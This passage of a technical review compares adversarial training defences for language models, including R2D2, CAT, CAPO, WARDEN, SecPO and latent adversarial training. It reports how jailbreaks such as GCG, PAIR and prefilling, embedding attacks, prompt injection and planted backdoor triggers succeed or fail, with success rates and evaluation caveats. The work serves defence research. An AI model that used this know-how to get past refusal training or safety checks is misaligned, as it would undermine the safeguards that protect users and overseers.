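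The same problem would affect a comparison of gradients before and after adversarial training. If a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt 99.9% of the time, the gradient of its refusal probability is tiny because the probability is close to 1. The gradient would shrink even if the nearest successful attack stayed at the same distance. Measuring the internal score $z$, or the distance to the nearest embedding that changes the model's decision, would avoid this problem.

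*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* reports that after fine-tuning, the model was less sensitive on unsafe prompts than before and more sensitive on safe ones. This is compatible with the Gradient Cuff result, although it seems to be the opposite, because the two studies used different kinds of harmful prompts. Most of those in the Gradient Cuff experiments were jailbreaks designed to get past refusal, whereas the fine-tuning study grouped its jailbreaks separately from its unsafe prompts. A model can be insensitive around a plainly harmful request that it reliably refuses and still be sensitive around a disguised one that it refuses only sometimes.

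### Predicting jailbreaks from embedding attacks

If sensitivity in embedding space matters for typed prompts, models that resist embedding attacks should also resist jailbreaks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on versions of the chat model Gemma they trained with a variant of CAT at different settings. Loss under embedding attacks correlated with loss under GCG at 0.99. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with four data points, so the correlation appears to rest on four closely related models.

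Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, ran a much larger test with 33 models and 300 harmful requests. They combined six attacks, including GCG, PAIR and a collection of jailbreaks written by people, and tried 727 prompts for each request. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of the 727 worked. They then checked how well three cheaper tests predicted this combined success rate:

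- an attack on the token embeddings
- direct prompting, which enters the harmful request unchanged
- prefilling, which starts the model's answer with words of agreement.

The full set of attacks took about 29 minutes per request on one processor. An embedding attack took about five seconds, and the other two tests took about one second.

Embedding attacks and direct prompting were the best predictors of robustness. Beyer and colleagues report a linear correlation of 0.87, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a rank correlation of 0.94, which measures only whether the models come out in the same order. The rank correlation is for direct prompting across model families. The linear correlation must be for embedding attacks, because direct prompting had a low one. Direct prompting succeeded less than 5% of the time on all but the weakest models, so its success rate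 could not track differences in robustness linearly.

Across families, the rank correlation was 0.79 for embedding attacks and 0.90 for direct prompting, so direct prompting ordered the models better. With fewer than 50 requests, however, many robust models have a success rate of exactly zero under direct prompting, and embedding attacks give a better ranking.

Direct prompting ranks models well even though it involves no perturbation and gives no information about gradients or curvature. This makes the results for embedding attacks harder to interpret, because a general tendency to refuse harmful requests may explain much of why some models resist all kinds of attack. That tendency would also make embedding attacks harder, so the success rates of embedding attacks and jailbreaks would be correlated even if smoothness played no part.

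Beyer and colleagues also followed one model, Llama-3-8B, through up to 300 steps of circuit-breaker training, a defence that disrupts the internal activations behind harmful answers. During training, the results of all three low-compute tests varied roughly linearly with the combined success rate, and direct prompting again gave the best ranking. To separate smoothness from readiness to refuse, researchers would need to compare models that refuse plain harmful requests equally often but differ in their sensitivity to small embedding changes.

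## Training against perturbed tokens and embeddings

To test whether perturbations during training make a model robust, researchers need to train models with and without them and keep everything else the same. Measurements of finished models cannot show this. Researchers ran the earliest experiments of this kind on BERT-type models to improve accuracy, not to study jailbreaks.

### SMART and FreeLB

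Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, fine-tuned BERT-type models on language tasks, some with so little data that a large model easily memorises its examples. To the usual loss they added a penalty on how much the output can change near each input:

$$\mathcal R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(\tilde x_i),f(x_i)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a sentence's embeddings and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of output probabilities. Jiang and colleagues describe the penalty as a measure of local Lipschitz continuity. It does not depend on the correct label, so a constant output minimises it even where the model is wrong. The region is tiny, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.00001 for each embedding entry, and the search for the worst point takes one step. A second part of SMART keeps each weight update from changing the model's outputs too much.

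SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small dataset that tests whether one sentence implies another, and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a much larger dataset of the same type. The smoothness penalty alone reached 71.2% on RTE and 85.4% on MNLI, while SMART's other part alone reached 70.8% and 84.8%. Either part alone gave all or nearly all of the gain on RTE, so the smoothness penalty was not essential there.

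*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) attacks the embeddings with several PGD steps. It computes the weight gradient at every step and then updates the weights once with the average, so the model trains on several points along the attack's path with almost no extra computation. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually lose clean accuracy under adversarial training, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

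They also compared the smoothness of RoBERTa models fine-tuned in three ways. They ran 2,000 PGD steps around each sentence to find the largest rise in loss within a small ball. The table gives the median rise in units of 0.0001, with the model's task score in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary training | PGD training | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (implication) | 5.1 (86.7) | 4.7 (87.4) | 3.0 (89.2) |
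| CoLA (grammaticality) | 6.1 (69.9) | 128.2 (70.8) | 1.4 (71.4) |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 102 (91.7) | 57 (91.2) | 36 (91.2) |

FreeLB made the models two to four times less sensitive by this measure. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models that are more invariant in the embedding space generalise better, but their figures only partly support this. On CoLA, PGD training made RoBERTa 21 times more sensitive but still slightly improved its score. On MRPC, FreeLB cut sensitivity by almost two thirds, but the score fell slightly. In a reasoning system described in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), FreeLB scored exactly the same as a simpler consistency penalty, and the developers dropped FreeLB to save training time.

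These models choose from a few labels, and the perturbations were too small to change the correct label. Chat models generate long answers, and their attackers can add or rewrite whole sentences.

### R2D2

An early attempt to train a chat model on a fixed set of attack prompts brought little robustness. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wanted to train on attacks against the current model instead, but a single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on an A100 processor. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), therefore spreads the search over the whole of training:

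1. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with a harmful target text that the attack tries to elicit.
2. Before each weight update, it draws eight prompts from the pool and improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model.
3. It updates the weights on these eight prompts and on ordinary conversations.
4. Every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

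The update combines three losses. The away loss is $-\log(1-p(t\mid x))$, where $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with the harmful target $t$. Minimizing it makes the harmful answer less likely. The toward loss is $-\log p(r\mid x)$ for a fixed refusal $r$, and minimizing it makes the refusal more likely. The third is the usual training loss on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model useful.

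Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral-7B for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B and 30.2% against Llama-2-13B. R2D2 made the model more robust to every attack they tried, but the gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, a tree-search variant of PAIR. They suggest that training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

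GCG could not reach a low loss on the R2D2-trained model even after many steps. In an image classifier, a similar failure could be a sign of gradient masking, and the same could be true here because GCG uses gradients to shortlist tokens. PAIR did better without using gradients, which is consistent with masking. But PAIR also rewrites the request, which R2D2 never does in training, and that could also explain its success. A suffix search that uses no gradients would help distinguish between these explanations.

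### CAT and CAPO

CAT keeps R2D2's three losses but perturbs embeddings instead of searching for tokens. For a harmful prompt $x$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$, Xhonneux and colleagues start from the prompt's embeddings and repeat

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_\delta\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})$$

ten times, keeping the change to each token within $\varepsilon$. An attack on an image classifier usually pushes the model away from the correct label, whereas this one pulls it towards a particular harmful answer. CAT then updates the weights on

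$$-\tfrac12\log f(y\mid x+\delta)+\tfrac12\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f(y_u\mid x_u).$$

The first term makes the refusal $y$ more likely, and $y$ is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third trains the model to give a good answer $y_u$ to a harmless prompt $x_u$. There are seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

CAT's second term, $\log p$, differs from R2D2's away loss, $-\log(1-p)$, most when the probability $p$ of the harmful answer is small. If the answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, $p$ is about one in a million. R2D2's loss is then already almost zero, while CAT's term keeps falling without limit as $p$ shrinks. In early experiments, CAT's term dominated training and produced models that stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cutoffs beyond which the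 toward and away losses have almost no effect. They also tried R2D2's version and found no setting that gave a robust model with any usefulness, possibly because that loss is so flat at small $p$.

Their second method, CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), needs no harmless examples. It compares the trained model $f_\theta$ with the original model $f_0$ and minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}-\frac1{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

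With $\beta=0.25$, the loss is zero when the difference between the two logarithms is 2, which means that the trained model's odds of refusing rather than giving the harmful answer under attack are $e^2\approx7.4$ times the original model's odds without an attack. Training stops raising the odds once they reach this target, which helps keep the model close to the original. The original model always receives the unperturbed prompt, because training became unstable when the original model's input was the attacked prompt.

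The paper's main text gives radii of 0.05 times the average embedding length for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for Gemma-2B and Phi-3-Mini, but its appendix lists 0.3 for the CAT versions of Gemma and Phi-3. Even at 0.3, a typical token's nearest neighbour would lie outside the ball, at three to four times its radius.

### The cost of an attack

R2D2 runs the model forward 2,565 times and computes gradients five times to update one attack. CAT and CAPO do each ten times, so they need about 128 times fewer passes per attack. Over all of training, Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 234,000 for CAT and 552,960 for CAPO. Their headline figure, a 299-fold reduction, compares R2D2 with CAPO. The reduction for CAT is about 708-fold.

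The count for R2D2 assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each, figures that come partly from settings in its public code. Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with eight attacks each, which would come to about 10.4 million passes. R2D2 would then need about 19 times as many passes as CAPO and 45 times as many as CAT.

The reported running times are more consistent with the smaller count of R2D2 updates. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one update at 1,568 seconds on one A100, so 2,000 updates would take about 870 hours, but Mazeika and colleagues used 128 processor-hours in total. Even with the smaller count, continuous training is much faster. CAT's 780 updates take about 42 minutes at 3.2 seconds each.

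### Robustness to text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model with 40 harmful requests, using GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after training.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 |
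| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

After CAT, GCG's success rate fell sharply for every model, although training never used a suffix. PAIR's success rate varied much more between models. It was 10% against Zephyr and 77.5% against the Mistral chat model, even though Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Zephyr's perturbation radius was one and a half times as large, and the two models had different chat training, so either difference could explain the gap.

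On the same 40 requests, GCG and AutoDAN never succeeded against R2D2. PAIR succeeded 60% of the time according to the paper's table and 40% according to its text. By either figure, CAT protected Zephyr better than R2D2 did against PAIR's rewritten prompts. R2D2 also refused many harmless requests.

CAT gave less protection in later attempts to reproduce it. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues retrained it with the public code for *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). GCG succeeded against their CAT version of Llama-2-7B 32.5% of the time, as often as against the untrained model. A released CAT model did little better, at 30%. The retrained Mistral and Zephyr models had GCG success rates of 32.5% and 22.5%, well below the untrained rates of 87.5% and 77.5% but well above the original CAT results. With 40 requests, each success counts for 2.5 percentage points,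 so chance explains some of the variation, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 5% and 32.5%.

### Giving more weight to hard prompts

Zhang and colleagues propose a variant, WARDEN, that keeps the same embedding attack but changes how training combines the losses. CAT and CAPO average the loss over the attacked prompts, which can hide a few prompts on which the model still fails badly. WARDEN minimises the highest average loss that any moderate reweighting of the prompts could produce. It measures the size of a reweighting by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

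If $\mathcal L_i$ is the loss on prompt $i$ and $\rho$ is the largest divergence allowed, the problem reduces to minimizing

$$\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\mathcal L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right)$$

over the model's weights and a single extra number $\lambda\ge0$. The constant $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable. Each prompt then influences the update in proportion to $e^{\mathcal L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. With losses of 1, 1 and 3 and $\lambda+\kappa=1$, the third prompt gets 79% of the weight. With $\lambda+\kappa=10$, it gets 38%, close to an equal share.

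The table compares retrained versions of CAT and CAPO with and without WARDEN. The WARDEN runs use the variant that recalculates the best $\lambda$ at every update. Attack success is the average over GCG, AutoDAN, jailbreaks written by people and plain harmful requests. The last column is the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and base method | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
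|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 → 5.8 | 100 → 95 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 → 6.5 | 97.5 → 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 → 4.5 | 100 → 100 |

WARDEN helped most where the base method had left many attacks working. The clearest case is Mistral with CAPO, where attack success more than halved with little loss of usefulness. Zephyr became more robust partly by refusing over half of the harmless requests. The method is also sensitive to its settings. With $\lambda$ fixed at 5, attack success on Mistral was 53.6%, higher than with CAPO without reweighting.

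WARDEN improves on CAT without enlarging the perturbation ball around any prompt or adding a smoothness penalty. This suggests that some of CAT's remaining weakness comes from particular prompts that training has not yet dealt with, rather than from a loss that is too steep everywhere.

### Training without the attack

CAT and CAPO also train a model to refuse a set of harmful requests, and that training alone might make it more robust. To check, Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3 with CAPO's loss but without perturbing the embeddings. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points for Gemma and rose by 2.5 for Phi-3, a change of one request each. With the perturbations, it fell by 52.5 points for Gemma and 25 for Phi-3.

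The perturbations are therefore necessary, perhaps because they flatten the loss around each prompt, as they do in image classifiers, or perhaps only because they make the training examples hard enough to learn from. A chat model already refuses many plain harmful requests, so it has little to learn from them without an attack. Training on equally hard examples far outside the perturbation ball, such as successful jailbreaks written by people, would help distinguish these explanations.

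### One-step training

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma with CAPO using a single attack step as large as the whole radius. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5% with one step and to 17.5% with ten. They conclude that one step gives similar robustness. The one-step model did slightly worse on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

In image classifiers, one-step training can look successful against weak attacks but fail completely against a longer attack at the same radius. The equivalent test for Gemma would be an embedding attack with hundreds of steps inside the training ball. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step model only with GCG, because attacks take so much computation. GCG does not search that ball, and it uses gradients to shortlist tokens, so masked gradients could also weaken it. PAIR and AutoDAN, which do not rely on the target's gradients to choose tokens,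 would have been useful checks. The evidence doesn't show that language models avoid the failure seen in image classifiers.

Xhonneux and colleagues checked the main models for gradient masking by removing the limit on the perturbation. The attack then drove its loss to zero on every model, so the gradients did eventually lead to harmful answers. This rules out the crudest kind of masking, but the gradients could still point an attack in the wrong direction when it has to stay close to the prompt.

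Harmful points may lie close to the original embeddings. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 500-step embedding attacks without special restrictions nearly always succeeded against every defence in its comparison. The successful vectors had almost the same length and direction as the original embeddings. For scale, the largest radius in the main text of the CAT paper corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.995. A defence can evidently stop many text attacks even though small changes to the embeddings still produce harmful answers.

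### The correlation between embedding attacks and GCG

The correlation of 0.99 between loss under embedding attacks and loss under GCG is the most direct evidence that models more robust to one attack tend to be more robust to the other, but it appears to rest on only four models. The sample size can be inferred from the reported p-value of 0.0075. For four data points, the two-sided p-value of a correlation $r$ is exactly $1-|r|$, which gives $r=0.9925$ and rounds to 0.99. For the same rounded correlation, the p-value would be below 0.003 with five points and above 0.06 with three.

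The models differ only in their values of $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$. Some models in these experiments were highly robust but had no measurable usefulness, and a few models that refuse everything could produce a near-perfect correlation on their own.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether a larger radius gave more robustness in the same experiments. According to the main text, larger radii are associated with more robustness and less usefulness. The appendix describes the reverse. As the radius rose from 0.0125 to 0.1, GCG's loss fell from 14.9 to nearly zero, so the attack became easier, while the score on a knowledge test rose from 0 to about 0.39. Both accounts fit a tradeoff between robustness and usefulness.

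### Embedding attacks against prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. If a user asks for a program that finds prime numbers and the attached data contains a request for an anagram of "fire", the model should write the program and ignore the request for an anagram. The correct response is the same with and without the injection. Resisting injections is therefore closer to the label invariance of image classifiers than refusing harmful requests is, so one might expect training on perturbed embeddings to work well.

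It did not in the experiments of Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*. They inserted ten extra vectors into each injected instruction in the training data, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". An attack then adjusted these vectors for five or ten steps to make Llama-3.1-8B follow the injection, and training taught the model to prefer the response to the user's real request. They tried three positions for the vectors. The attack success rates were:

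| Position of the ten vectors | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered through the injection | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Between two sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| At the end | 4.4% | 2.2% |

Training on fixed text, with no search for stronger attacks, gave 1.8%. Some of the embedding-trained models also became much less capable. With ten steps between sentences, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, fell to 25.9%, compared with 46.7% after training on fixed text. Chen and colleagues concluded that the embedding attacks were ineffective and switched to searching for text.

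The success rates come from six fixed injection templates, and the model trained on fixed text had seen similar templates in training, so its 1.8% is weak evidence of how well it resists attackers who adapt. The table below adds three adaptive attacks: a genetic search, TAP, and PISmith, which trains a separate model to write injections. "Searched text" means training on injections found with a version of PAIR, which made 240 attempts for each example. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

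| Training | Fixed templates | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 |
| Fixed text, DPO loss | 1.8 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| Embeddings, DPO loss | 2.2–7.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Searched text, DPO loss | 2.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Searched text, SecPO loss | 1.4 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

With the same DPO loss, the model trained on searched text also did slightly worse on the templates than the one trained on fixed text, at 2.3%, but it was far more robust to adaptive attacks. The best embedding-trained models scored 2.2% on the templates. Only adaptive attacks could show whether they were as weak as the fixed-text model or as strong as the searched-text model, so their robustness is less well established than the loss of capability.

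The loss function is another difference from CAPO. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model to prefer one response to another, relative to the original model. Let $y$ be the response to the user's request and $\hat y$ the response to the injection, with $x'$ for the prompt that contains the injection and $x$ for the same prompt without it. The loss that Chen and colleagues propose gives each response $r$ a score $s(r)$ and favours a higher score for $y$ than for $\hat y$:

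$$s(r)=\log f_\theta(r\mid x')-\log f_0(r\mid x),\qquad \text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y)-s(\hat y)]\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $f_\theta$ and $f_0$ are again the trained and original models. DPO gives both models the prompt with the injection, $x'$. It therefore keeps the trained model close to the original model's behaviour under attack, which is the behaviour that training should remove. The SecPO loss instead keeps it close to the original model's behaviour without an attack.

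CAPO also gives its original model the unperturbed prompt. All six embedding experiments used DPO. For models trained on searched text, replacing DPO with the SecPO loss cut the genetic attack's success rate from 29.2% to 12.3%, so the same change might have helped the models trained on embeddings.

The size of the perturbation is harder to compare, because the ten vectors had no stated radius. The optimiser changes each entry by roughly 0.0005 per step, so in ten steps a vector of 4,096 entries can move by up to about 0.32. If a typical embedding has a length of about 1.3, that is a quarter of its length, more than the radii of 0.05 to 0.1 in CAT's main text. Too small a perturbation is therefore an unlikely explanation. But CAT moves every token of the prompt, whereas these attacks moved only the ten inserted vectors. Ten steps always gave a lower success rate than five, so more steps might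 have lowered it further, though capability usually fell as well.

CAT always trains towards the same short refusal, so a model can succeed by learning to refuse whenever the topic is harmful. A model can't resist prompt injection by recognising a single topic or giving a stock reply, because an injected instruction is often harmless in itself and the right response is a full answer to a different request. If CAT owes much of its success to a general habit of refusal, embedding perturbations should help less against prompt injection, which is what the six experiments suggest.

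Chen and colleagues also reused the injections they had found for Llama to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The genetic attack's success rate fell to 13.3% with the SecPO loss, compared with 60.9% with DPO on the same injections and 93.7% after training on fixed text. Unlike the attacks in the min-max objective, the reused injections were never chosen as the worst case for Qwen's current weights, yet they protected it almost as well as they had protected Llama. Varied and persuasive examples, combined with a suitable loss, can evidently provide much of the protection without a search for the model's own weak points.

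## Training against perturbed latent activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's internal state directly, in the hope of covering failures for which nobody has found a prompt. Many different prompts may cause the same internal failure. For example, a role-play, a translation and a string of gibberish could all lead to an internal state that resembles the state for a harmless request. A text search finds harmful prompts one at a time, and an embedding attack stays close to the prompt it starts from.

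### Covering unknown prompts

Casper and colleagues credit earlier posts by Paul Christiano (2019), Evan Hubinger (2019) and Adam Jermyn (2022). Hubinger called the approach relaxed adversarial training. Relaxing a search problem means allowing more solutions so that one is easier to find. LAT does this by letting the attacker choose any internal state within the radius, including states that no prompt produces.

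As before, $h$ turns text into activations and $k$ turns activations into an answer. Suppose an unknown prompt $x'$ makes the model fail, and a known harmful prompt $x$ of the same length has activations close to it:

$$\|h(x')-h(x)\|\le\varepsilon.$$

If the model behaves well on $h(x)+\delta$ for every $\delta$ of size up to $\varepsilon$, and $h(x')$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $h(x)$, then the model also behaves well on $x'$, even though $x'$ never appeared in training. Nobody knows in advance how far apart the two activations are, and the argument fails if the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$.

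Latent training makes $k$, the map from activations to outputs, smoother, but it doesn't directly limit the sensitivity of $h$, the map from embeddings to activations. If $h$ has a local Lipschitz constant of 10, a change of 0.1 to the embeddings can move the activations by 1. A model that withstands activation changes of up to 1 is then only guaranteed to withstand embedding changes of up to 0.1.

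### Latent training on images and text

Casper and colleagues applied LAT to an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model, so their experiments compare the two domains directly. They first fine-tuned each model on poisoned data to implant trojans, hidden responses to particular triggers. They then fine-tuned it on clean data while perturbing either the input (the token embeddings, for the text models) or a hidden layer. In a third version, they added random perturbations of the same size as LAT's to the hidden layer.

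The attacks were untargeted, meaning they searched for the change that most increased the loss on the correct output, as PGD does with images. Casper and colleagues repeated the training at several radii and plotted clean performance against robustness. The best results form a curve, and a larger area under it means a better tradeoff. The percentages below show how much more LAT increased this area than input-space training did.

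| Task and model | Perturbed layer | Unseen attacks | Trojans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 | After the last convolutional block | 68% | 68% for patches, 1.5% for natural features |
| Descriptions of injuries, DeBERTa-v3-large | 3 of 24 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Text generation, Llama-2-7B | 4 of 32 | Not tested | Better on one dataset, worse on the other |

LAT had a large advantage on images but almost none on text. The image advantage was partly due to a weak baseline, because pixel training made most saved versions of the classifier less robust to the 18 unseen attacks. In text classification, LAT gave the best results where clean and robust performance were well balanced, but it did not always beat embedding training or even random perturbations.

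Casper and colleagues measured how likely Llama-2-7B was to produce undesirable text, without trying any jailbreaks. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, latent adversarial training (LAT) suppressed harmful text better than embedding training for the same loss of ordinary performance. On a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, the two methods did about equally well. Both experiments also tested how well the methods removed the same set of trojans. LAT did better on Anthropic's data, but embedding training did better on BeaverTails. Some runs of every method, including random perturbation, made a trojan harder to remove.

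LAT perturbs the image network much closer to its output than the text models, which makes the two harder to compare directly. In the image network, only an averaging step and a linear layer follow the perturbed activations, so the class scores are a linear function of those activations. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can therefore reduce the margin by at most $\varepsilon$ times a constant that depends on the last layer's weights, and LAT mainly trains for a wide margin at that layer. In the text models, more than 20 nonlinear layers follow the perturbation, so LAT also has to deal with gradients and curvature in those layers.

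Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept those with good clean and robust performance. They found latent adversarial training less predictable than input-space training and its perturbation radius hard to interpret. Rescaling the radius to match each neuron's normal range made no clear difference. Altinisik and colleagues' estimates of intrinsic dimension suggest perturbing the embedding layer in generative models, but the Llama-2 results are mixed and don't show which layer is best.

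### Targeted attacks on activations

Sheshadri and colleagues changed the attack so that it steers the model towards a particular harmful answer. If $y$ is a refusal, $\hat y$ a harmful answer and $p$ the model's probability for an answer, the attack minimises

$$-\log p(\hat y\mid h(x)+\delta)-\log\big(1-p(y\mid h(x)+\delta)\big).$$

The model then trains under this perturbation on the same loss, with $y$ and $\hat y$ swapped. This gives the toward and away losses used in R2D2. Also as in R2D2, an extra loss on unperturbed harmless conversations preserves ordinary behaviour. This extra loss was the usual training loss on good answers for Llama-2, and a penalty on any change from the original model's output probabilities for Llama-3. The penalty generally worked better.

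The attack perturbs the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, with a separate radius for each layer. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, and they chose four evenly spaced layers after trying other options. Their full method also perturbs the token embeddings. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs. Refusal training uses the same kind of losses without perturbation.

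| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Embedding and latent attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt, an older token search | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many example dialogues plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the drop in GCG's success, but it made PAIR more successful. The perturbations reduced PAIR's success, but they also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 63.9% to 61.3%.

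The Llama-3 experiment doesn't separate the effect of latent perturbations from that of embedding perturbations. On Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues tested embedding training with and without the latent attack. Embedding training alone reduced PAIR's success rate to 3.0% and GCG's to 1.9%. Adding the latent attack gave the best average robustness but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, from 0.622 to 0.586. Both versions needed about nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training, whereas R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. R2D2 used about 36 times as much processor time as the version with the latent attack.

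The success rates depend heavily on the judge. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 model rises from 8.9% to 54.0% with the HarmBench judge. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) later tested the released LAT version of Llama-3 on a different set of requests. Averaging the results from three judges, they found success rates of 9.1% for GCG and 20.7% for PAIR, compared with 0.9% and 3.3% in the original evaluation.

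### Targeted and untargeted training

Untargeted LAT is closer than targeted LAT to adversarial training on images. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a version on chat models in which the attacker only makes a refusal less likely. It did about as well as targeted LAT or slightly worse against most attacks, and much worse against GCG and prefilling, but it reduced general performance less.

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) also compared untargeted and targeted training on Llama-3-8B. With requests from HarmBench, PAIR succeeded 39.0% of the time after untargeted training and 11.3% after targeted training. An adaptive attack, which builds a prompt template by random search, succeeded 85.5% of the time after untargeted training and 12.9% after targeted training. With requests from AdvBench, an older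 collection, the gap for the adaptive attack was much smaller, at 77% and 67%.

The number of possible outputs may explain why the target matters more for chat models than for image classifiers. Pushing a ten-class image classifier away from the correct class always causes an error, because every other class is wrong. An attack that pushes a chat model away from a refusal may produce only gibberish, which is not a harmful answer, so training against it addresses failures that no jailbreak author wants. A target restricts the search to the relevant failures, but the developer has to know roughly what those failures look like.

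Removing backdoors (also called trojans) is a good test of how much the developer needs to know. Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models with backdoors that made them give harmful answers after a secret phrase. They trained each model with DPO to prefer harmless answers, both with and without latent attacks. The training data included other examples of harmful text, but not the secret phrase or the model's own backdoored answers.

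A separate model scored the answers given after the secret phrase, giving safer answers higher scores. For one backdoor, the average score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with latent attacks. For another, the averages were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0. The latent attacks lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point and caused no clear loss of answer quality when the secret phrase was absent.

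These results are much better than those Casper and colleagues got with trojans in Llama-2. Casper's trojans produced nonsense strings, unlike anything in the later training. Sheshadri's backdoors produced harmful text, which the latent attack was also designed to elicit. LAT can evidently defend against an unknown trigger if the developer knows what kind of behaviour it sets off. The evidence that it defends against wholly unforeseen behaviour is weaker.

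Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to make models forget dangerous knowledge. The language model Zephyr-7B scored 62.5% on a multiple-choice biology test where guessing gives 25%. An unlearning method that trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely reduced the score to 37.4%, and adding latent attacks reduced it to 26.9%. But after up to 20 rounds of training on the same two examples, the model unlearned without latent attacks scored 63.0% and the one unlearned with them scored 55.4%, so most of the knowledge had remained in the weights.

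### Removing the refusal direction

LAT normally searches a ball of possible perturbations. Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Yu and colleagues introduced, replaces the search with one direction that it calculates in advance. The method builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. At each layer, this direction is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts:

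$$r=\operatorname{mean}\,h(x_{\text{harmful}})-\operatorname{mean}\,h(x_{\text{harmless}}).$$

Yu and colleagues subtract $r$ from the activations at every layer for some of the harmful prompts and train the model to refuse anyway. They recalculate $r$ every four updates, because the activations change as the model learns, using the last-token activations of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

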